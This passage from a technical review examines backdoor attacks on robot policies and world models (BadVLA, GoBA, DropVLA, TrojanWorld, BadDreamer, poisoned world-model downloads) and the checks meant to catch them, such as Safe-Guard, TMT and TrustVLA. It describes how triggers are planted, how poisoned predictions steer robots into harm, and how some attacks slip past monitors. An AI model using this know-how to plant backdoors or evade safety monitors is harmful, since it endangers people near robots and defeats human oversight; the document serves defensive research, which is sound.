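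The policy first proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which covers about a second of movement. The video part of the model keeps those commands fixed and predicts what the cameras will show at the end. A small separate network called Safe-Guard then receives the current images, the predicted images, the robot's state and the commands. It gives each command $k$ a risk score $r_{t,k}$ between 0 and 1, and gives the chunk as a whole another score, $r_t^{\text{whole}}$. The highest score decides:

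$$\rho_t = \max\left(r_{t,1}, \ldots, r_{t,16},\ r_t^{\text{whole}}\right), \qquad \text{block the chunk if } \rho_t \ge \tau$$

If the chunk passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the robot backs its arm off a little, takes new images and runs the policy again to get a new chunk. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that already takes 92.

Safe-Guard learned from examples what a bad outcome is. Shan and colleagues altered the movements in good demonstrations, for instance by lowering the hand too far or opening the gripper too early, and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. Most of the hazards were collisions or objects that slipped, fell or lost their support.

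To test whether prediction helped, the researchers retrained Safe-Guard with different sources of future images. They tested each version on 1,600 chunks proposed by the policy, 96 of them hazardous. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe chunks accepted, so a check that approved everything would score 50%.

| Future images that Safe-Guard receives | Balanced accuracy | Added prediction time |
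|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | None |
| The future that the policy predicts while still choosing its commands | 81.1% | None |
| Prediction by a separate world model, given the commands | 83.0% | 31 ms |
| Prediction by the policy's own video model, given the commands | 85.3% | 29 ms |
| Prediction by a much larger video model, given the commands | 87.2% | 640 ms |
| The real outcome, from the simulator | 89.9% | Not applicable |

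Showing Safe-Guard predicted images of the future improves its performance about half as much as showing it images of what actually happened. Better video models should narrow this gap, but Safe-Guard still makes mistakes with the real images, so even perfect prediction would not eliminate its errors.

The check also reduced accidents while the robot was working. In 400 simulated trials, it cut the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed slightly more of its tasks. A version without predicted images cut the share to 16.8%. More than half of the benefit therefore came from examining the present scene and the commands, which doesn't require a world model. Prediction helped most with accidents in which objects slip or fall, because these are harder to foresee from the commands alone.

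The researchers staged 60 dangerous runs on a real arm. Hazards occurred in 43 of them without the check, in 13 with a version that had no predicted images, and in 6 with the full check. In one of the three scenarios, which comes fairly close to a test of sabotage, the researchers changed the policy's commands to aim the hand three centimetres too low before passing them to Safe-Guard. The fingers hit the table hard in 14 of 20 runs without the check and in 1 of 20 with it. Safe-Guard scores a command without information about its source, so a bad command from a backdoor should be no harder to catch than the same command from a bug. However, its training data included table collisions produced in much the same way.

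Safe-Guard catches fewer hazards of types it wasn't trained on. When Shan and colleagues left one type out of the training data and then tested on it, Safe-Guard caught 61.3% on average, and only 44% for gradual slips. An attacker who can choose the harm would presumably choose an unusual one.

Safe-Guard's false alarm rate depends on whether one counts chunks, trials or rejections. In one set of simulated trials, it wrongly rejected 5.3% of safe chunks. A trial had about 24 chunks, so if they were independent, about 73% of harmless trials would contain at least one false alarm. Roughly four out of five rejections were unnecessary. These false alarms are tolerable because each usually causes only a retreat of about 1.4 seconds, rather than a shutdown that needs an engineer. On the real arm, Safe-Guard raised a false alarm in only three of 60 runs without a staged hazard.

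### The mug, the knife and the standard of harm

The imagined-outcome check is the only one of the three that would examine what the arm is about to do with the knife. Whether it would stop the arm depends on what Safe-Guard has learned to treat as harmful.

Safe-Guard might catch the hazard if the knife were about to touch a person's hand. The training data include knives moving towards a hand and sharp objects approaching an animal model, but these make up only 126 of the 7,392 hazardous examples, and Shan and colleagues call this category preliminary. In a small test, Safe-Guard caught all seven cases in which a knife would touch a hand and raised no false alarms in 14 safe ones.

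The more likely failure is that the arm picks up the knife without hitting or dropping anything and puts it somewhere it shouldn't be. Under the researchers' labelling rules, gripping an object that isn't part of the task counts as an unintended contact, so in principle this is a hazard. But Safe-Guard doesn't receive the user's instruction. If the arm made the same movement, Safe-Guard's inputs would be practically the same whether the user had asked the robot to pass the knife or put away the plate, so it would have to infer from the scene which object the user meant.

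The check also has trouble with longer hostile plans, because it considers only about one second at a time. Carrying a knife to a sofa takes many seconds, each of which looks harmless. Even with ordinary accidents, Safe-Guard had accepted an earlier chunk that set up the hazard in 12 of the 39 hazardous trials that remained in one set of tests. Predicting further ahead would help only if the predicted images stayed sharp, and on the real robot they blurred after about 0.3 seconds.

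A defender could also check whether the predicted future fits the instruction, for example by asking a general multimodal model, which can read text and look at images. Shan and colleagues tested ten such models on 300 questions about physical hazards. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best, with 81.0% balanced accuracy, when given the task, the predicted images, the hand's path, the rules and some examples. The three models tested with all of this information typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer, which is far too slow for a moving arm.

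Seven of the ten general models also flagged at least 86% of the safe scenes in which a robot was cutting vegetables beside a person, apparently reacting to the knife and ignoring where the person's hands were. A model like that would probably stop the arm in the mug example, but it would be useless in a kitchen because it would also stop most safe cutting. None of the questions covered whether the robot was doing the right job, so the accuracy of such a check on off-task behaviour is unknown.

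### The case for using these checks against backdoors

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that ran any of the three checks on a backdoored policy. The nearest result was *TMT*, whose detector monitors the policy's internal signals. World-model checks are therefore a proposed defence against backdoors, by analogy with their use in detecting anomalies and failures.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that a safety world model is stronger than a text filter or a symbolic rule checker because it can predict a short way ahead. They recommend judging the whole proposed movement, not only the next command. If the risk is high or the prediction is uncertain, the robot can slow down, take another look, plan again or ask a person.

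Backdoors make this argument more attractive because a trigger may be an ordinary object, a word or a joint angle, but a robot that causes physical harm has to move in a harmful way. The driving-risk monitor on the Jetbot cut the success of a real backdoor from 95% to 25% without any information about the trigger, which shows that judging behaviour can work. However, that monitor could react only once the car was driving dangerously, and the full-size vehicle in the same study began to brake only in the last half second. An imagined-outcome check applies the same idea before the movement begins.

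The main objection is that the check may share the policy's faults. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's assessment of a system is more useful when the world model is independent of that system. WAtcher's most accurate practical version lacks this independence because it takes its predictions from the policy's own video model. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if this model cannot predict a hazard, the system may both propose the hazardous action and accept it. A supplier who has poisoned the policy may also have altered the video model.

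Balanced accuracy on the policy's proposals was 83.0% with a separate world model and 85.3% with a shared one, compared with 80.2% without any prediction. The shared model is the sensible choice for a defence against accidents, but a buyer who distrusts the supplier should accept the small loss in accuracy and get the world model from somebody else. Even then, both models may depend on the same camera. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical sticker beside a glass door that hides the door from the safety check, which then approves a path straight into the door.

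The predictions must also come from the commands the robot will execute. Wang and colleagues discuss BadWAM, an attack that changes a world-action model's commands while leaving its predicted future almost the same. In simulation, it made robots fail at their tasks. A monitor that checked only the predicted future would detect nothing unusual. WAtcher avoids this problem by making a new prediction with the commands held fixed. Wang and colleagues note that no one has shown that BadWAM can get past an independent monitor.

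Liu, Chen and colleagues want researchers to report how often a check predicts that an action is safe when it turns out to be unsafe, but they found no public benchmark that records the information needed to calculate this. A test for backdoors would also need harmless runs with the trigger object in view. Without them, a check that stopped the arm whenever a mug appeared would seem to work perfectly.

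Such a test is feasible because LIBERO has been used both for backdoor attacks and as a source of hazards for Safe-Guard. A policy such as OpenVLA doesn't predict video, so it would need a separate world model. DropVLA is probably the easiest attack to catch, because Safe-Guard has already been trained on more than a thousand examples in which the gripper opens too early. It is less clear whether the test would catch BadVLA, which often makes the arm drift and miss the object, because a missed grasp doesn't count as a hazard unless the arm hits something. GoBA would be the hardest to catch, because it makes the arm pick up the wrong box and put it down in the wrong place, which a check without access to the instruction may not flag.

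## When the world model itself carries the backdoor

The reasoning about the mug and the knife depends on nobody having tampered with the world model, which is becoming harder to assume. Large world models are expensive to train, so developers have good reason to download them. Several attacks published since June 2026 control a robot by corrupting only its world model.

### How a false prediction becomes a bad action

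Some robots use a world model to plan while they are running. At each step, the planner proposes many short sequences of actions, runs each one through the world model and scores the predicted result:

$$J(A) = \left\| \hat{z}_H(A) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|^2$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $\hat{z}_H(A)$ is the predicted state after the last one, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ describes the goal in the same internal form. A low score means that the sequence should end near the goal. In an invented example, moving right takes an arm to its target and moving left takes it into a wall. An accurate world model scores these moves 1 and 9. If a backdoored model gives them false scores of 8 and 2 when the trigger is in view, the planner still works correctly by picking the lower score, and the arm moves left into the wall.

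Other developers use the world model's predictions to train a controller, often called an actor. The actor tries actions in the predicted world and learns to prefer those with a high predicted reward. If the predictions are false in one kind of situation, the actor learns to act badly in that situation and continues to do so on the real robot. In some driving systems, a separate action module converts the world model's internal description of the future into a path.

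### A clean controller on a poisoned download

Riaño and colleagues attacked both planners and actors. Their attacker tampers only with the downloaded world model, and everything the user adds to it is clean.

The poisoned model maps every image containing the trigger to nearly the same internal state. Around that state, its predictions make the attacker's chosen action look best, so the user's own planner or training process selects it.

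The researchers tested planning with LeWorldModel on the first four tasks in the table and actor training with DreamerV3 on the other four. The trigger was a red patch added to the camera image. Planning results are success rates, and actor results are scores out of 1,000. The last column gives the matched controls, in which an untampered model received the same patch.

| Task | Poisoned model, without → with trigger | Untampered model, without → with trigger |
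|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm reaching) | 78% → 11% | 81% → 52% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87% → 29% | 87% → 87% |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 82% → 1% | 96% → 94% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 67% → 25% | 68% → 60% |
| Walker walk | 961 → 42 | 940 → 940 |
| Cheetah run | 861 → 1 | 887 → 875 |
| Quadruped walk | 519 → 209 | 591 → 585 |
| Walker run | 445 → 40 | 579 → 540 |

In seven of the eight tasks, the patch did little harm to an untampered model, so the backdoor must account for most of the damage. In Reacher, however, the patch alone caused a drop of 29 percentage points, which could explain a good part of the 67-point fall. Riaño and colleagues' conclusion that the trigger itself doesn't cause the failures is therefore only partly right for Reacher. The evidence that the backdoor controls the arm is stronger. On a scale where 1 means that the arm's action points exactly in the attacker's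 chosen direction, the poisoned planner averaged 0.95 and the untampered one about zero.

In Walker walk and Cheetah run, the actor produced the attacker's action on all six joints at every triggered step. On the quadruped, only eight of the twelve action dimensions followed the target. The quadruped actor's clean score was also about a quarter below that of an actor trained on an untampered model, which a buyer with a reference score might notice.

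Choosing a different task offered little protection. For Walker run, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, and the user trained the actor to run. Two of the six joints moved opposite to the direction the attacker wanted, but the robot still failed. Changing the planner's settings didn't help much either. Across all the settings tested on Reacher, at least 81% of triggered steps closely matched the attacker's action. The attacker still needs to know whether the user will plan with the model or train an actor in it, because each requires a different attack.

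A red patch would be unusual in a robot's surroundings, but the attack also worked on Reacher when the trigger was a new colour for the arm or a blue tint over the whole scene. The tint could pass for a change in lighting. The researchers ran all the experiments in simulation and didn't test whether a real camera would pick up the triggers reliably.

Ordinary quality checks would often miss the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned models with seven untampered ones on clean data, using measures such as prediction error. Three of the poisoned models were within the normal range on every measure, while the fourth clearly stood out. Four models are too few to estimate how often an attacker would hide the backdoor successfully.

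Clean fine-tuning, which is further training on trusted data without the trigger, was a poor repair. On Reacher, it reduced the share of triggered steps that closely matched the attacker's action from 95% to 39%, but the arm still succeeded in only 8% of triggered runs, compared with 52% for an untampered model (see table). On Walker walk, the same repair left the attacker in control of every triggered step. A much more aggressive version made the scores nearly equal, at 648 without the trigger and 670 with it, but the robot lost about a third of its normal performance. This version also cut an untampered model's score to 156, so a user could easily ruin a good model while trying to clean it.

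### An effect that outlasts the trigger

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a magenta sphere as the trigger. The simulator places it in the scene halfway through a run and keeps it there for about 16% of the run. The researchers call the sphere physical because nobody edits the camera image afterwards, but they used no real sphere or camera.

Their attacker trains a complete agent, then alters only its world model, and the victim keeps the original actor or planner. The attacker therefore knows which actor or planner the false predictions have to influence. This makes the job easier than in Riaño and colleagues' study, where the attack has to work on an actor that doesn't exist yet.

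The tests covered DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which use actors to choose actions, and TD-MPC2, which plans its actions. The four benchmarks include simple simulated bodies, robot arms and a muscle-driven hand, though TD-MPC2 ran on only three. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. The table shows how far the backdoored agents' actions were from the attacker's target, where zero is a perfect match. Each range spans the benchmark averages.

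| Agent | Sphere in view | After the sphere has gone | Untampered agent, after the sphere has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.89–1.15 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.03–0.32 | 0.01–0.38 | 0.93–1.17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.70–0.98 | 0.78–1.03 |

The two actor-based Dreamer agents kept following the attacker's target after the sphere disappeared, while TD-MPC2 mostly returned to normal. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since the Dreamer agents carry a running summary of what they have seen and TD-MPC2 plans afresh from a few recent images. In one task, TD-MPC2 lost about 18% of its score when the sphere appeared briefly and 99.8% when it stayed in view throughout.

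In Riaño and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the robot returned to normal once the trigger was gone, even with DreamerV3. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues trained their backdoor to persist. When they left out that part of the training on one task, the distance from the target after the sphere disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.80. Training a backdoor to persist also makes a failure harder to investigate, because the camera image at the moment of failure may show nothing unusual.

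The evidence on task failure is noisier, because each condition had only ten runs. On the RoboDesk benchmark, the sphere cut R2-Dreamer's success by 90% with the backdoor and not at all without it, which is convincing. On the muscle-driven hand, it cut success by 50% with the backdoor and 25% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The attack was also somewhat sensitive to the sphere's position. In one task, the sphere always caused failure in its original place, but moving it two centimetres lowered the failure rate to 67% in two of the four directions tested.

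Huang and colleagues adapted three existing defences and tested them on a single DreamerV3 task. Pruning parts of the network reduced the performance loss from 50% to 28%, mainly by weakening the effect after the sphere had gone. None of the three defences stopped the agent from following the attacker's target while the sphere was visible.

### A rider who disappears from the predicted road

The driving example has a simpler chain of causes. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked VaViM, a model that predicts video from a car's front camera. A separate action module, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal description of the future.

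Each poisoned training clip has eight frames. The first four show an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, and the last four show the original road, which had no rider. From these clips, the world model learns to predict that this rider is about to vanish. In fine-tuning, 5% of the clips were poisoned, and the action module was trained only on clean driving data.

When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the poisoned model left the rider out of every predicted frame in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a cleanly fine-tuned model. The planned path kept going where the car should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of tests with the poisoned model and 17.5% with the clean one. Both failures occurred together in 86.2% of tests with the poisoned model and 12.5% with the clean one.

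The clean system's mistakes help confirm that losing the rider from the prediction leads to the unsafe plan. When the clean system left the rider out of its prediction by mistake, its plan was to keep going about two-thirds of the time, compared with only about 6% when the rider stayed in. The action module evidently relies on the predicted road, whether a backdoor or an ordinary error has removed the rider from it.

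Shuai and colleagues don't report how far the planned path moved on average, in metres. In the example they illustrate, the clean system steers left around the rider, while the backdoored one plans a straight line towards the rider. Their measure records whether the car keeps going, not how close it would have come to the rider. They also compared plans on recorded clips without letting the car drive on, so they measured no collisions.

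The backdoor was only moderately specific. A rider in blue set off the full chain in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Those rates are high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and the backdoor would also endanger other cyclists. Standard tests would probably not reveal it, because the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary video and driving data.

### Reaching a policy through its training data

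An attacker can also compromise a robot policy through a world model without changing the world model's weights. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest supplier whose robot recordings show safe behaviour but contain faint changes to the video frames. When a developer feeds these frames to a world model to generate more training material, the model produces misleading results, and the policy learns from them. The supplier needs detailed knowledge of the developer's world model. The researchers carried out the full attack on one simple simulated navigation task, where altering 5% of the starting images planted a backdoor and left normal performance unchanged. They also made Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large video model, generate scenes of a robot arm doing something dangerous, such as putting a gun in a gift box.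 Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the object, the camera position and the wording of the request. They didn't train a robot on these videos, because the model still generated objects appearing from nowhere and physically impossible grasps.

### When the check shares the fault

An imagined-outcome check that shares the robot's poisoned model can fail together with it, because one trigger can cause the bad action and hide its consequences. For a triggered run,

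$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{unsafe action}) \times P(\text{check misses it} \mid \text{unsafe action})$$

In a hypothetical example, a robot acts unsafely in 80% of triggered runs. If a separate check misses 20% of those cases, harm occurs in 16% of triggered runs. If the check shares the poisoned model and misses 95%, harm occurs in 76%. Tests on accidents without the trigger would not reveal this difference, because the shared model may predict those accidents well.

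A check that used the poisoned VaViM model from *BadDreamer* would look for a collision on a road from which the rider had already disappeared, and would probably approve the plan. Nobody has run this experiment, but it would need little more than the existing models and clips.

A prediction-error check has a better chance of catching the backdoor here, because the next camera image will still contain the rider. The mismatch should recur for as long as the model keeps erasing the rider. But the clean model also lost the rider in nearly a fifth of the tests, so a sensitive alarm would often go off even when the model has no backdoor.

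The same check could do much worse against Riaño and colleagues' attack if it compares internal states rather than images. The poisoned model converts each triggered image into nearly the same state, and it predicts that the attacker's action will keep the robot in that state. Prediction and observation would then agree while the trigger stayed in view, and differ only when it first appeared. This is an inference from the attack's design, not a measured result. Riaño and colleagues also point out that the comparison is possible only after the robot has taken its first bad action. An actor training inside the model's predictions has no real observations to compare them with.

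Real feedback offers some protection. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), Chen, Ji and Guo disturbed camera images to corrupt the predicted future. A policy that kept correcting itself from new observations barely changed, while a planner that relied on the predictions failed in nearly all of its 20 runs on one task. Li, Yang and Wang found in *BadWAM* (2026) that small disturbances to the input can also harm a robot's actions while the predicted future still looks normal.

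### Separate models, provenance and other sensors

A separately trained world model is the most direct remedy, but Shan and colleagues tested one only on accidents, not on backdoors. The second model also needs different training data, because even two models with different designs could both learn that the yellow rider vanishes if developers fine-tuned them on the same poisoned driving logs. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend ensembles, in which several models make the same prediction and disagreement is a warning. This should help with ordinary overconfidence, but models built from one poisoned download would probably all predict the same false future.

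A trusted model could also help before deployment. In Riaño and colleagues' tests, the poisoned model's longer predictions drifted slightly further from reality even on clean data, but the difference was too small to recognise without a matching clean model to compare it with. A buyer will rarely have one, although a smaller, less accurate model from another source might still be good enough to reveal that a rider has gone missing.

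Provenance checks establish where a model or dataset came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend them for recordings, maps, generated video and downloaded weights, but the checks are untested against these attacks. A digital signature would not stop Riaño and colleagues' attacker, who publishes the poisoned file and would sign it. It could help against *BadDreamer*, where the attacker edits camera footage, because if the car signed its footage at the time of recording, the edited frames would no longer match the signature. An auditor could also search for objects that vanish between frames, as a rider does in every poisoned clip. Shuai and colleagues tested neither idea.

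In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered the recorded outcomes of some robot actions in the training data, keeping each change close to the model's normal prediction error. The poisoned data got past the statistical filters they tried and a training method meant to resist outliers, and the resulting world models led to bad plans. Unlike a backdoor, their attack has no trigger and lowers performance generally, so a user would be more likely to notice it in normal use.

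Sensor cross-checks compare the camera with other instruments, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend them mainly to catch false readings. In *BadDreamer*, the world model makes a wrong prediction from a correct camera image, so comparing the camera with lidar would raise no alarm because their readings would match. A more useful check would compare the planned path with the lidar reading and brake if something solid is in the way, whatever the world model predicts. The experiments used only a front camera, so the value of this check is unknown. It would also do little about harmful actions that don't involve a collision, such as putting an object in the wrong place.

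Riaño and colleagues tested a method for detecting the trigger in incoming images. It mixes each new image with several clean ones and measures how much the world model's internal state changes, because a triggered image tends to produce the same state whatever it is mixed with. The method separated triggered from clean images perfectly, but did no better than chance once the researchers adapted the attack to evade it. Even if a detector worked, the robot would still have to act after detecting a trigger, because its controller must issue a command at every step. A stationary arm can stop, but a walking robot or a car in traffic needs a fallback controller that doesn't depend on the suspect model.

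## Detectors that watch the policy's own internal signals

Riaño and colleagues looked for triggers in the internal state of a world model, and other researchers have built detectors that look for them inside the policy. In a VLA policy, each small patch of the camera image and each piece of the instruction becomes a list of numbers called a token. Successive layers update these tokens, and the policy turns the result into an action. A detector can record the tokens along the way and compare them with those from ordinary runs.

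An internal detector checks for consistency within the policy instead of in the outside world. A prediction-error check compares the camera image with a world model's prediction, whereas an internal check can compare one layer's output with a separate network's prediction based on the layer before. In the example of the mug and the knife, the prediction-error check would probably find nothing, because the arm moves as commanded. The internal check has a better chance, because the mug must change the policy's processing somewhere to change its actions. This check requires access to that processing, which a user has with a downloaded model but usually not with one behind a supplier's API.

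Researchers had already used internal signals to predict ordinary failures. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes a method called SAFE, in which a small network predicts failure from a VLA policy's internal representations. This works because those representations tend to differ between successful and failed runs. According to the survey, the main weakness of such scores is that they measure whether behaviour resembles what the policy was trained on, rather than whether the task succeeded. This is a particular problem with backdoors, because an attacker may have trained the policy on the harmful behaviour.

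### How TMT scores a run

*TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a detector designed for backdoored VLA policies. The defender runs the suspect policy without triggers, then trains two small networks on its internal signals. The policy doesn't change, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is or have a clean copy of the policy.

The first network learns what the tokens entering the policy's main stack of layers normally look like. During training, it receives tokens mixed with random noise and learns to tell the two apart. In use, it receives the real tokens $X$, along with an average of the tokens from the policy's previous decision, and its output gives a reconstruction $\hat{X}$. The score is the average squared error:

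$$s_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\,\big\|X - \hat{X}\big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is how many numbers each token contains. If the reconstruction is off by about 0.1 on every number, the score is 0.01. If an unfamiliar input raises the error to 0.5, the score rises to 0.25.

The second network predicts how each token will change between one layer and the next. Let $\Delta_i$ be the actual change in token $i$ and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ the predicted one. The detector averages the errors of the $K$ tokens with the worst predictions:

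$$s_{\text{change}} = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } K} \big\|\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i\big\|^2$$

Using only the worst tokens should help detect small triggers, because an average over the whole image could hide an object that covers a few patches.

TMT raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. The researchers set both thresholds using the highest score in each harmless run, and the false alarm rates below apply to whole runs.

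### The test on unfamiliar tasks

The main test used a version of OpenVLA on LIBERO's Long suite. The detector learned from harmless runs of three tasks and then monitored new tasks. This is hard because a new task also changes the policy's internal signals.

The TMT researchers compared their method with ten other detectors. They adapted nine from work on image and language models or from general anomaly and failure detection. The tenth, from *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), was, like TMT, designed for VLA backdoors. Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the false alarm rate in brackets.

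| Detector | What it examines | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Input tokens and changes between layers | 100% (0.57%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| TrustVLA | Uncertainty inside the policy | 100% (0.57%) | 18% (50.86%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| ReDiffuser | How familiar the situation is | 100% (4%) | 15.14% (0.29%) | 22.8% (0%) |
| STRIP | Response to disturbed images | 22.57% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 0.8% (2%) |
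| TeCo | Response to corrupted images | 0.57% (7.71%) | 5.71% (0.86%) | 6% (1.6%) |
| DeDe | Reconstruction errors | 0.57% (3.43%) | 2% (6.86%) | 0% (0%) |
| DUP-MS | Statistics of internal representations | 0% (0.29%) | 4.86% (0%) | 1.6% (2%) |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from typical representations | 0% (43.71%) | 42.86% (42.86%) | 20% (16.8%) |
| RND | The robot's state | 1.43% (8.57%) | 0.57% (37.43%) | 16.8% (30.4%) |
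| LogpZO | Image features and the robot's state | 0% (2.86%) | 0.29% (41.43%) | 10% (40%) |
| FIPER | How familiar the observation is | 0% (1.71%) | 5.14% (1.14%) | 26% (0%) |

ReDiffuser and TrustVLA matched TMT's detection rate on BadVLA, but both detected fewer than one in five GoBA runs. The TMT paper suggests that this is because BadVLA disrupts the robot's movements, whereas under GoBA the robot reaches for a box, grasps it and carries it away. Each of those actions could belong to a legitimate task. They are wrong only because the user asked for something else, which a detector of abnormal movement does not check.

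That explanation fits ReDiffuser and TrustVLA, but the other eight detectors did badly on BadVLA too. Much of their trouble came from the unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers let every detector learn from harmless runs of all the tasks, RND detected 99.2% of BadVLA runs and 85.8% of GoBA runs, and ReDiffuser detected 100% and 69%. The drop from BadVLA to GoBA remained but was much smaller, except for FIPER, which detected more GoBA runs (69.6%) than BadVLA runs (30.4%).

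Some of the failures also look like problems with the alarm rule. On BadVLA, FIPER gave practically every triggered run a lower score than every harmless run, but it raised alarms only for high scores. STRIP's scores also separated triggered from harmless runs fairly well on GoBA, but its threshold was too high to catch more than 4% of the triggered runs. A team that specialised in one of these methods could probably have got better results from it.

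### An incident has to come first

TMT's reported detection rates, including 83.43% on GoBA, apply only after the detector has used an incident to choose which layers to watch. The second network can predict changes between any two neighbouring layers, but the detector watches only one pair. It chooses that pair after the input score has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layer predictions have confirmed that something was unusual.

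On unfamiliar tasks, nearly all the useful detection came from the chosen pair of layers. The input score alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs, although it detected every BadVLA run. TMT would therefore probably miss a GoBA attack if the robot encountered its first trigger during an unfamiliar task. On familiar tasks, the input score alone detected 95.4% of GoBA runs, so TMT would usually catch a first GoBA attack there.

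This condition also makes the comparison less even, because TMT used a triggered run to decide where to look, while the other detectors learned only from harmless runs. The researchers call their comparison "post-hoc" without explaining the term. It usually describes an analysis designed at least partly after seeing the data, and such results often look better than they would in a fresh test.

In practice, a developer should record harmless runs of every task the robot will do. When all tasks were familiar, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA runs with a false alarm rate of 0.6%, and all DropVLA runs with a false alarm rate of 1.25%. The developer must also be sure that the recorded runs are harmless, which is harder when the trigger is an ordinary object. If the trigger is a mug and one was on the table during recording, the detector could learn to treat the triggered state as normal.

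The timing of the alarm also matters. Under GoBA, it came almost as soon as the trigger appeared, before the arm could have done much. Under DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks, it came an average of 5.68 decisions after the trigger, and each decision produces several movements. DropVLA can open the gripper almost at once, so the alarm would often come after the robot had dropped what it was holding.

The alarm may come so early under GoBA partly because the detector is reacting to the sight of an unfamiliar box, since the harmless runs had no box in them. Adding a harmless new object to a familiar task and counting the alarms would help test this, but the TMT paper doesn't report such a control.

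### GoBA on other policies and a real arm

The researchers also tested GoBA on two other policies, again with unfamiliar tasks, and describe these results as preliminary. On π0.5, a successor to π0, TMT detected 87.67% of triggered runs with no false alarms. On a smaller policy called VLA-Adapter, it detected 83.33%, with false alarms in 0.67% of harmless runs. TMT's lead over general anomaly detectors was much smaller on these two policies. FIPER detected 86.67% of triggered runs on π0.5, with false alarms in 8% of harmless runs, and ReDiffuser detected 79.67% on VLA-Adapter, with false alarms in 1.33%.

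The physical test used π0.5 on a real arm with four pick-and-place tasks, two for training the detector and two for testing it. In one example, the user asked the robot to put a carrot in a pot. When an aubergine was on the table, the robot picked up a knife instead and moved it to the middle of the workspace. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

RND, a much simpler method from 2018, did exactly as well. It had detected almost no GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks in simulation, so the physical tasks were probably easier to tell apart from the attack. The test had 30 runs per task. Even if that means 60 harmless runs in all, a detector that flags 5% of harmless runs on average would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

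### Finding the trigger and painting over it

TrustVLA (Fu et al., July 2026) tries to remove the trigger from the image so that the robot can keep working after an alarm.

It first computes a score $R$ that summarises how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image at each layer. Normally, this uncertainty varies across the scene. In the backdoored policies that Fu and colleagues studied, the trigger made it almost uniform. If $R$ rises above a threshold $\tau$, the system looks for image patches that receive unusually strong attention in the policy's later layers. These patches may not contain the trigger, because the object the robot is supposed to pick up also attracts attention.

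The system then covers each suspect region in turn and calculates the score again. It accepts a region $S$ as the trigger if

$$R(\text{image}) > \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(\text{image with } S \text{ covered}) \le \tau.$$

The region can cover at most about 6% of the image. If the system finds a region that brings the score back to normal, it fills that region in to match the surroundings and gives the altered image to the policy. If it finds none, it reports a problem.

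Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on BadVLA and on INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive later training on clean data. It detected 99.5% of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 triggered INFUSE runs. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 harmless runs for either attack. With the trigger in view, the policies completed no tasks without TrustVLA and 84.0% to 97.6% of tasks with it, depending on the suite and the attack. Monitoring took 6 to 21 milliseconds per decision in harmless runs.

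Most of the remaining failures happened because the system covered the wrong area. When the researchers gave it the location of the BadVLA trigger, average task success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

TrustVLA also helped on a real robot arm running π0.5 poisoned with BadVLA, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. In a task of putting strawberries in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 17 of 30 runs without the trigger and one of 30 with it. TrustVLA raised the success rate with the trigger present to 15 of 30. In a block-stacking task, the corresponding figures were 28, one and 24.

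In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA detected 18% of GoBA runs, which is hard to reconcile with these results. It also raised alarms in 50.86% of harmless runs in the same test, so runs with an alarm were less likely to be attacks than runs without one. Unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole explanation, because TrustVLA detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs when all the tasks were familiar. The TMT team may have adapted it badly, but their version detected every BadVLA run.

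The more likely reason is that the attacks differ. BadVLA gives triggered images very different representations, which are easy to spot inside the policy. GoBA's attacker only adds demonstrations, and the policy may process the toxic box much like any other object it has learned to pick up. Fu and colleagues say that their method should handle physical objects, but they don't claim that it handles triggers that are part of the task's meaning. They developed it on two attacks that leave a similar internal trace, which GoBA apparently doesn't leave.

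*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) presented Bera, an earlier system with a similar design. Three of the researchers later worked on TrustVLA. Bera compares each image token with tokens from successful harmless runs and flags those far from the usual range. It then narrows these to the tokens that also attract unusual attention in the deeper layers. A decoder rebuilds the image, replacing those patches with content inferred from the rest of the scene.

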